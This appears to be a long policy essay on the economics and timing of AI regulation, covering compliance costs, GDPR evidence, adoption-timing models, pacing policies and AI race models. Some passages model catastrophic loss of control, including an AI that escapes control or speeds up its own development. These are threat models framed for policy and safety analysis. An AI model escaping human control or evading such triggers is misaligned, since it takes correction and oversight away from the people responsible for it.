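David Sacks bases his complaint about audits on their fixed costs. A $1 million audit costs 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.005 percent for one that earns $20 billion. Delay affects even the largest developers. If a model stays near the frontier for six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that time.

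### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, such as forming a health and safety committee and setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to study how labour rules affect patenting.

The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so economists also examined how firms responded when their export markets grew. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because growing to 50 employees would bring new duties.

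Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent. That lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent, which would leave the economy about 1 percent smaller after ten years. Most of the loss comes from firms that innovate less once they reach a certain size. In a press summary, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen say that they counted only the costs of the rules, and that the rules might still be worthwhile if society values job security highly enough.

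California's SB 53 also has compute and revenue thresholds, so a growing developer could have a similar reason to hold back. The incentive from the revenue threshold is probably much weaker, because a duty that costs $1 million a year is only 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a fast-growing company won't stay near it for long. The compute threshold is easier to stay under. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that high compliance costs under the EU's AI Act encourage companies to get round the rules while obeying their letter.

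The French rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones. A firm that is going to cross the size threshold anyway has a reason to make the move worthwhile with a major invention. If AI developers behave the same way, a size threshold would slow minor improvements more than large jumps in capability. It would then reduce growth somewhat without doing much to slow the advances that most worry safety researchers.

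### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Jia, Jin and Wagman found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) that the GDPR reduced investment in new technology firms. In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues compared deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. Relative to American ventures, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent, and the amounts invested fell by 13.15 percent. The fall in deals by EU investors was not statistically significant.

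Uncertainty probably explains much of the difference. Courts had not yet tested the law, and many of the large platforms that start-ups depend on did not say how they would comply until around the deadline. Investors on another continent found it harder to judge which start-ups were safe investments. Many joined deals led by Europeans instead, and the probability of a joint deal rose by about 37 percent.

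An unrelated boom in American start-ups would also look like a European loss in this comparison. Two of the four economists received support from Data Catalyst. The Data Catalyst Institute had earlier publicised larger estimates, of 26.1 percent fewer monthly EU deals and 33.8 percent less money per deal, as a lesson for American privacy law. The funding is a good reason to want independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

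*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store, reported a much larger effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the arrival of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The economists estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

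Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which was also subject to GDPR, had no similar drop.

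This is a strong objection to blaming GDPR for the whole decline. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR therefore deterred some products, though the study can't reliably show how many.

GDPR covers companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, whereas SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for a few very large developers. The drop in start-up funding after GDPR is therefore a poor guide to how a rule for frontier developers would affect investment. It is more relevant to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, which cover many smaller companies. Uncertainty affects investors under both kinds of rule, and a secret testing framework could make them nervous even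 if it covered only five companies.

Transparency rules may also discourage research by helping competitors. *How does ClinicalTrials.gov Impact Company Innovation?* (2024) finds that companies more involved in clinical research patented less after American disclosure rules for drug trials came into force, though the effect was smaller for large firms. AI laws that require developers to publish safety procedures but not research plans should carry less of this risk.

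### Estimates for AI rules

Several estimates of what AI rules cost come from people with a stake in the answer. The figures in the table come from *Red Teaming AI Policy*, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), and Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The Colorado figure appears in an article by Crenshaw for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants federal action to replace differing state laws.

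| Rule | Who has to comply | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule under Biden's AI order | Up to 15 frontier companies | About 333 hours each per year | US Commerce Department |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of 5 to 15 percent of AI applications | About €10,000 each, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for some to verify compliance | European Commission |
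| The same | The same | Up to €400,000 | Center for Data Innovation, a think tank |
| AI Act, staff training | Every company that provides or uses AI | Up to €1,000 each per year | European Commission |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Up to 52,326 businesses | $21,874 to $32,810 each in the first year | Economists hired by California |
| Colorado's AI discrimination law | Companies covered by the state law | 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output | Common Sense Institute |

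The two figures for high-risk systems differ 40-fold, largely because they cover different costs. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the Center for Data Innovation included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. The Commission left it out because it believed that most AI companies already had one. The lower figure could be right for a maker of medical devices, which probably has such a system, and the higher one for a new start-up, which probably doesn't.

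The actual costs of the EU's AI Act will not be known for some time. Commission staff concluded in November 2025 that no reliable calculations existed because most of the Act did not yet apply. The EU has since postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

In a survey of 44 companies, 75 percent complained of unclear requirements or missing guidance. From the survey answers, the European Commission estimated that a lack of technical standards showing companies how to comply would raise the cost of the rules for high-risk AI by about 34 percent, or €68 million to €204 million a year. A government could avoid that cost without weakening the rules by finishing the standards before the rules take effect.

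Staff training is a mild duty, but it becomes expensive when it applies to everybody. At €1,000 for each of roughly 223,000 companies, it would cost about €223 million a year. The Commission expected the much more demanding high-risk duties to cost between €100 million and €500 million. The Commission proposed removing the training obligation from companies.

The contrast is similar in the United States. Industry groups called the Commerce Department's cost estimate too low, and one cryptocurrency executive suggested up to $815,500 per company each year. For 15 companies, that would total at most about $12 million a year, while California's rules on automated decisions would cost businesses about $835 million in their first year. Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of the California rules at $18 billion to $28 billion, but the annual figures in the same article add up to about $2 billion to $3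 billion.

SB 53 probably costs leading developers little. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that companies that already publish the required information in the reports accompanying their models would count as complying with that part of the law.

The Chamber's argument that a patchwork of state laws is costly also needs careful reading. Crenshaw writes that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 between 2020 and 2025, after excluding nearly 400 unrelated to AI. Only 175 of the 1,116 became law. Nobody has to comply with bills that fail, though they may still worry investors.

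### Whether safety rules increase trust

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that buyers often can't tell a reliable AI system from an unreliable one. Suppose half the systems on sale are worth €100 to a buyer and half are worth €20. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most €60, the average value. If a good system costs €70 to make, makers of good systems leave the market and only bad systems remain. Economists call this a *market for lemons*, after the American term for a bad used car. A trustworthy certificate that cost €10 would let good systems sell at a profit.

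Experiments support the first step of this argument. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found similar effects in three experiments, in which labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than simple ones.

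But these researchers measured what people said they would do, and intentions often don't become purchases. The first of the three experiments had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. Participants were also responding to a label, so the results show a certificate can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it.

de Almeida and colleagues also found that seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled systems less. Labels may therefore move customers from one company to another without increasing the total number of users. That would be useful if the unlabelled systems were less safe. If their makers simply couldn't afford certification, it would give large firms another advantage.

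Accidents can slow adoption too. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year. A rule that prevented such an accident could have helped the business. The case shows how regulators and investors react, but we can't infer from it whether passengers would have stayed away.

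Rules can also discourage adoption directly. Organisations that use AI told the European Commission that their main difficulties with the AI Act were a lack of standards and guidance, and uncertainty about which rules applied to them. A sudden restriction, such as the order that took Anthropic's models offline, gives businesses a reason not to depend on a single model.

Narrow rules against catastrophe are unlikely to win many customers, because most people never notice them. Someone choosing a chatbot has little reason to ask whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. The case for such rules depends on the harm they prevent. The argument that safety rules build trust is more plausible for products such as medical AI, where a hospital can ask for a certificate before it buys.

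### Whether rules can lead to better inventions

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that some regulations, such as environmental rules, can encourage innovation. The weak version of this *Porter hypothesis* is that firms invent new ways to comply. The strong version is that these inventions save firms more than the rules cost them.

Good evidence supports the weak version. In the study of car patents, which Aghion also worked on, firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology. Evidence about other kinds of regulation is mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite research in which stronger job protection increased innovation, possibly because workers had less reason to fear that employers would take the gains from their ideas and then fire them. They also cite a study in which innovation rose in Spain after the government relaxed a labour rule tied to firm size.

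The strong version is harder to believe as a general rule, because companies already have a reason to make profitable inventions without a rule forcing them to. It could hold where customers can't tell which products are safe, or where a company that paid for safety when its rivals didn't would fall behind them. AI rules are too new for anyone to know whether they leave developers better off.

Regulation can also lead companies to invent ways round it. The French labour rules shifted patents towards technology that replaces workers. A rule based on training compute could similarly encourage developers to find algorithms that need less compute, which would make powerful models cheaper for everyone, including attackers. A rule that required safeguards to withstand a certain level of attack would instead encourage developers to build better safeguards.

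### How a government could measure the cost of its own rules

Before a rule takes effect, officials should ask a sample of companies to record the hours and money they already spend on safety. Without this baseline, nobody can separate the cost of the rule from the cost of work the companies would have done anyway, which was the main issue in the dispute over quality management systems. The sample should include small firms and companies that decide not to enter the market. Rinehart reports that when Congress's auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Governments should therefore replace their forecasts with recorded costs as soon as they can.

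For a rule that covers thousands of companies, a government could randomly choose which ones start six months early, then compare prices, product launches and investment in the two groups. If a random start is impossible, it needs a comparison group that faces the same market conditions, as Apple's app store partly did for Google's. Officials should also check whether companies cluster just below a size or compute threshold.

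These methods won't work well for frontier models because there are too few developers. If ten companies release four models each in a normal year, a rule that prevented 10 percent of releases would remove only four. Chance alone could easily change the total by six from one year to the next. Officials would learn more by recording how long each review takes, what the developer has to change and whether the delay was the government's fault. An independent auditor could check these records without publishing trade secrets.

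A government could test the trust argument by offering certification to randomly chosen suppliers of medical AI and counting how many hospitals buy and keep using their products. If a rule reduces the value each user gets from AI by 4 percent, the number of users must rise by just over 4 percent to compensate, before counting any harm prevented. The government should also estimate that harm, because a rule that reduces value more than expected may still be worth keeping. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, but it could start collecting baseline data now, before the duties for high-risk systems apply.

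## When to act: triggers, delays and limits on pace

A well-designed safety rule can still come too early or too late. Lawmakers who act early have to guess what the hazard will be, and a rule based on a bad guess burdens harmless products and misses dangerous ones. If they wait for clear evidence, companies and public services may already depend on the technology, and changing course becomes expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He advised introducing technology in small, flexible steps, so that society learns quickly and can correct mistakes at little expense.

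AI makes it harder to choose between acting early and waiting, because compute thresholds soon go out of date and nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Forecasts are of limited help. Winter and Bullock give the example of solar power in *Radical Optionality*. For over a decade, forecasts repeatedly predicted that its growth would level off, but the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year.

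### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Delay is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that they learn simply as time passes. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it when that happens will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, so more sectors should adopt the technology over time.

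In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. Under the best plan, the technology reaches every sector in about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and in almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

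In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster growth calls for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. The abstract of the published version limits this result to cases in which the damage is large.

The example takes decades mostly because it assumes that danger takes 20 years to appear. If danger took two years on average to appear and nothing else changed, adoption would reach every sector in about 12 years under the same formula. The model therefore supports holding back the riskiest uses more than it supports any particular timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a similar "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and the others wait until a set date.

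*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers the opposite case, in which people discover harm only by using AI. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 percent chance that AI is harmful and does 3 of damage per period. The first period alone has an expected value of 1 − 1.05, or −0.05, so a government that ignored learning would refuse AI. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it isn't, society gains another 1 in the second period, worth 0.9 today. The expected gain from this is 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59, which brings the total value of trying AI to about 0.54, compared with 0 for refusing it.

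More generally, if people can undo adoption, full use is worthwhile when

chance of harm < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and δ the weight on the second period. With these numbers the limit is 49 percent. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own working gives a plus.)

The next table applies the model to a 30 percent chance of harm, at which AI looks worthwhile in advance, and a 35 percent chance, at which it doesn't. Laboratory tests, where available, detect a real harm half the time.

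| How people learn about harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best initial use at 30% chance of harm | Best initial use at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 59% | 46% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

The same technology, with the same chance of harm, can warrant either immediate full use or no use at all. Gans adds that laboratories are poor at detecting harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation because AI can do their assignments. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* concludes that governments should run more small experiments instead of pausing development.

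Learning from use is a good approach to harms that society can notice and survive, but it doesn't help if the first sign of harm is an engineered pandemic. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats catastrophic risk separately.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. At each date, the regulator sets a maximum equal to how far it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. This *adaptive speed limit* changes as evidence comes in.

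Suppose the limit allows a scale of 3 in January. Good test results might raise it to 5 by June, while bad ones would leave it at 3. A company that finds a fault the regulator has missed can stop at 2. The company is keener to expand than society is, so the regulator can assume the company has a good reason to hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however much keener than society it is to expand. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

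The rule that performs best in the worst case may not perform best on average. The model also includes only one company. A company with rivals might push up to the limit for fear of losing customers, regardless of its own test results.

Together, the three models imply different timing for different uses. Early adoption makes sense for hospital scheduling software, because a hospital can withdraw it if it makes mistakes and will learn most by using it. Waiting makes more sense before releasing open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them and tests can reveal many of a model's biology skills in advance. An adaptive speed limit best suits scaling up frontier models, where people learn from both tests and experience.

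### A price or a limit

A government that wants slower development could also charge companies a fee for each step instead of limiting the number of steps. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches. If a government knew exactly what each step was worth to companies, a fee and a limit could produce the same result. In practice it has to guess, so it can't be sure how many steps companies will take under a fee or how much they will give up under a limit.

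The better choice depends on how steeply harm rises. Let *m* be the rate at which the harm from one more step increases, and *c* the rate at which that step's value to companies falls. If both rates are constant and the government misjudges how much companies value the steps, then

error under a fee = (m/c) × error under a limit

where the error is the distance from the ideal number of steps. If *m* is three times *c*, the fee misses by three times as much. If *m* is a third of *c*, it misses by a third as much. A limit is therefore safer for a hazard that rises sharply beyond some level of capability, as loss of control may do. A fee suits harm that grows evenly with use.

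Governments can also combine a tax on risky research with a quota on experiments. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a fixed tax and a hard quota together give the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns.

When governments regulate the pace of AI development, they face a similar choice between capping the risk and setting the length of the delay. If they cap the risk allowed each month, nobody knows how long companies will need to comply. If they instead pause development for a year, they can't know in advance how much safer AI will be at the end.

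### Promising both safety and speed

Politicians would like to promise limits on both the danger from AI and delays to its development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when they could keep both promises. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of control over AI. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also appear in Gan's study of compute shares. The danger comes partly from running each model and partly from each advance to a stronger one. Three-quarters of it falls in the last three months.

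The government promises to keep the hazard rate below about 4.9 percent a month, or roughly 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, about the time a rival would need to catch up. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If a company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The total is 17.2 months, or more if research is less productive:

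minimum time = 17.2 months / productivity

Productivity here is expressed as a fraction of the derived value. At 0.57, safety research alone takes the full 30 months. Below that, no policy can fulfil both promises. At 0.5, for example, the research would take more than 34 months.

The company also has to develop its models, so 0.57 isn't necessarily enough. Gan proposes that the company put all its compute into safety research for a year and then follow its original development schedule, a year late. Its compute doubles every six months, so after the year's delay the development research it originally planned takes only 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to more safety research.

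This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work. At a productivity of 1, the plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance.

Under this policy, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The percentage is fairly low only because the services become much more valuable towards the end of that period. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a government keeping such a policy in place.

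With better evidence about safety research, the promises would cost customers far less in lost services. If the government could be sure that the productivity of safety research was at least 1, the company could learn for 7.5 months and continue serving customers after that. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value of services over five years, but about half of the value in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

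A monthly ceiling also lets risk build up, so a company could obey it every month and still leave the world in great danger. A hazard rate of 4.9 percent a month adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The risk is far lower under Gan's plan because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Gan's inputs are judgments rather than measurements, and the least certain is the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that capping each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute, and concludes that each month of such research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of this derived figure,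 so a government can't use them to judge whether today's safety research is good enough.

Changing the other inputs gives these thresholds, each relative to the productivity derived for that version:

| Assumption | No policy works below | Learning first works from |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, with a proportionally lower ceiling | 0.57 | 0.69 |
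| Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of safety knowledge stops working as models improve | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The overall chance of catastrophe makes no difference here, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with it. If the ceiling stayed at 4.9 percent a month while the danger was much lower, the promises would be easier to keep. Slower development also makes them slightly easier to keep, but the share of five-year services lost by learning first rises from 13 to 43 percent, because customers go without for four years.

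The last row matters most because the plan to learn first depends on lessons from today's models still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, a productivity of 1 is no longer enough for the plan to work.

In the model's main scenario, a one-year pause at the very start that moves research compute into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. No later start does better, although researchers could then study stronger AI systems. Even if safety research triples in productivity and half of the early knowledge is lost, waiting nine months for the best moment lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so uncertainty about the best date is a weak reason to wait in this model.

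Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the rules don't affect how fast compute grows. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the one about measurement looks especially optimistic.

### Comparing the pacing proposals

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed four ways to pace leading developers: pausing research, reserving shares of compute for customers and safety work, making companies use older models for their AI research, and capping monthly risk. Gan estimates the effects of these four policies and two variants. Each policy in the table delays development by up to a year, except the one that takes compute only from customers, which causes no delay. A negative number means the policy makes catastrophe more likely.

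| Policy | Fall in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | The same, if safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 59 | 35 |
| One-year pause, with research compute moved to safety | 55 | 35 |
| More compute for safety, taken only from customers | 29 | 15 |
| One-year pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 | 8 |
| Monthly cap on risk | 11 | −21 |
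| Older models for AI research | 7 | −6 |

Most of the benefit of a pause comes from moving compute into safety research early. A pause that does this reduces risk more than four times as much as one that gives all the compute to customers.

The monthly cap does badly in this version because companies slow down only when they reach it. By then their models are already dangerous, so slowing down makes the companies spend more months with dangerous models. The problem is late compliance rather than the cap itself, since a company that learned first could meet the same cap with far less risk.

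The main political proposals are less precise. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The letter is mainly about gaining the ability to slow down, which even someone who opposes a slowdown today could support.

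Amodei's November 2026 plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A developer with two such models a year would wait four to six months in total, although its researchers could keep using the older model. Gan's results suggest that the wait would achieve much more if companies had to spend it on safety research.

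David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" rests partly on the fixed cost of audits, but Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt small developers. The thresholds don't address the broader worry that today's leading developers would help write the standards that later competitors have to meet. A government could reduce that risk by having independent experts set the tests.

Voluntary action by one company seems to delay dangerous capabilities very little. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the delay. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's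 smaller-scale research continues and the decision doesn't bind its competitors.

The six weeks could still be worthwhile if they make the next model harder to steal. But a law that delayed only large training runs might have the same weakness. To slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by months, a law would probably also have to limit the research between training runs and cover every leading developer.

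### Preparing without slowing down

Governments can also prepare to act without yet restricting anyone. Winter and Bullock propose that they avoid over-regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. Their list includes:

- reporting requirements for frontier developers
- protection for employees who report dangers
- secure ways to share information with allies
- legal definitions that officials can update quickly
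- staff and facilities for testing models
- security standards that protect model weights from theft

Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative to both industry self-regulation and restricting frontier models until developers prove them safe. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announces the essay, concedes that some safety measures reduce innovation and some deregulation is risky, but argues that innovation and safety don't always conflict.

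Preparation can save more than it costs. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous ability appears within three years, and each month without a suitable rule would then cause $2 billion of expected damage. If preparation cuts the government's response time from 18 months to 6, it prevents an average of $4.8 billion of damage (0.2 × 12 × $2 billion). Testing staff and reporting systems would cost far less.

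This approach overlaps with the low-regret measures that Fist and colleagues recommend. But a low-regret measure such as better software patching protects people without further action, while a testing agency protects them only if officials act on what it finds. Keeping options open therefore works best for hazards that give some warning, and for governments that are willing to respond. It offers much less protection if the first model that can escape control does so within weeks.

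Winter and Bullock's claim that companies would face only negligible burdens also seems too optimistic if testing before release becomes mandatory.

### How to write a trigger

A *trigger* is a condition, written in advance, that brings a stronger measure into force. It lets a government leave developers alone while evidence of danger is weak, then act without a new political argument when stronger evidence arrives. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching each policy to its own kind of evidence. Safety measures should depend on what models can do, help for workers should depend on changes in the labour market, and investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts.

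The report gives two examples of events that should make governments revise their plans: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. The first would make a good legal trigger because testers can check whether a model finishes such projects. The second is vague. If AI writes 90 percent of a laboratory's code but people choose every experiment, one official could put the automated share of research at 90 percent and another at 20.

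The right level for a trigger depends on how long the government needs to respond:

trigger level = dangerous level × (1/2)^(response time / doubling time)

A government that prepares in advance can act later and on better evidence. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI models' hacking ability doubles every five months. At that rate, if passing a law takes 15 months, the government has to start when models are at an eighth of the dangerous level, and it would be hard to tell that early which models will ever become dangerous. If officials already have the legal power and staff to act within five months, they can wait until models reach half the dangerous level.

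False alarms also matter when choosing a trigger. If a test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models and officials test 20 a year, they can expect one false alarm a year. Requiring positive results from two independent tests would cut that to one in 20 years. But if each test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, the pair would catch only 81 percent. A sensible compromise is to let one positive result start a closer examination and require a second before restricting anything.

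A complete trigger has four parts. This example concerns AI that could speed up its own development, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What testers measure | Whether the model completes at least half of a secret set of research projects that would each take a skilled team two weeks |
| Who decides | A public testing agency reports within 10 days; a named official then has 5 days to confirm or reject the result, with published reasons |
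| What follows | The developer may not use the model to build its successor, and moves a fixed share of research compute to safety work; customers keep their existing services |
| How it ends | When the model passes agreed tests of control, or after 90 days unless the official renews the measure on new evidence |

Separating the tester from the official who decides makes it harder for either to distort the result, whether to help a favoured company or to avoid a political fight. The government should also choose a measure it will still want to use when the trigger is met. If half the economy depends on a model, a threat to switch it off isn't believable, and developers will plan on it staying on. A limit on using the model for further AI research is easier to impose because customers barely notice it.

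Ending a pause on AI development suddenly can create a new danger, because compute keeps growing during the pause and developers can then move faster than before. If doubling the pace of development more than doubles the risk, this catch-up could undo some of the pause's benefit. Lifting the pause in stages, with a temporary speed limit, would reduce this problem.

The two endings in the example can also conflict. The restriction could expire on a fixed date while the model is still dangerous, but requiring the model to pass a safety test first could keep the restriction in place for years if research goes badly. Gan's calculation shows that if safety research is unproductive enough, no policy can guarantee limits on both the delay and the danger, so the law should specify in advance which limit takes priority. In the example, the restriction ends on the fixed date unless an official produces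 new evidence. For a hazard that could kill millions of people, it would be more reasonable to keep the restriction until the model passes the test, and require a legislative vote to lift it sooner.

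## What rival countries do to a mixed policy

A trigger that pauses risky AI research in one country doesn't pause it anywhere else. If a rival promotes AI and skips the safety measures, a country with a mixed policy could lose its technological lead and still be harmed by the rival's models. How serious this risk is depends on which measures need the rival's cooperation and on how far ahead the country is.

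### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

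Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, which gives

leader's safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 40 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas to races in which chance determines each team's ability.

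| Race | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, abilities from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same, with enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same, with enmity 1 and five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, abilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

An AI race is safer when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team takes the most risk when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Publishing test results could therefore make the race more dangerous, since rivals would learn how close it is.

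### Whether fear of catastrophe stops a race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe cost more than victory is worth. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Depending on how they rate the danger, the prize and their chances, there are four possible results:

- Both pause, because racing isn't worth the danger.
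- Both race, which is most likely when they are closely matched.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but may race if they don't.
- The leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more plausible as people grow more afraid of losing control of AI. Their evidence is mainly open letters and opinion polls, which don't show what governments think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

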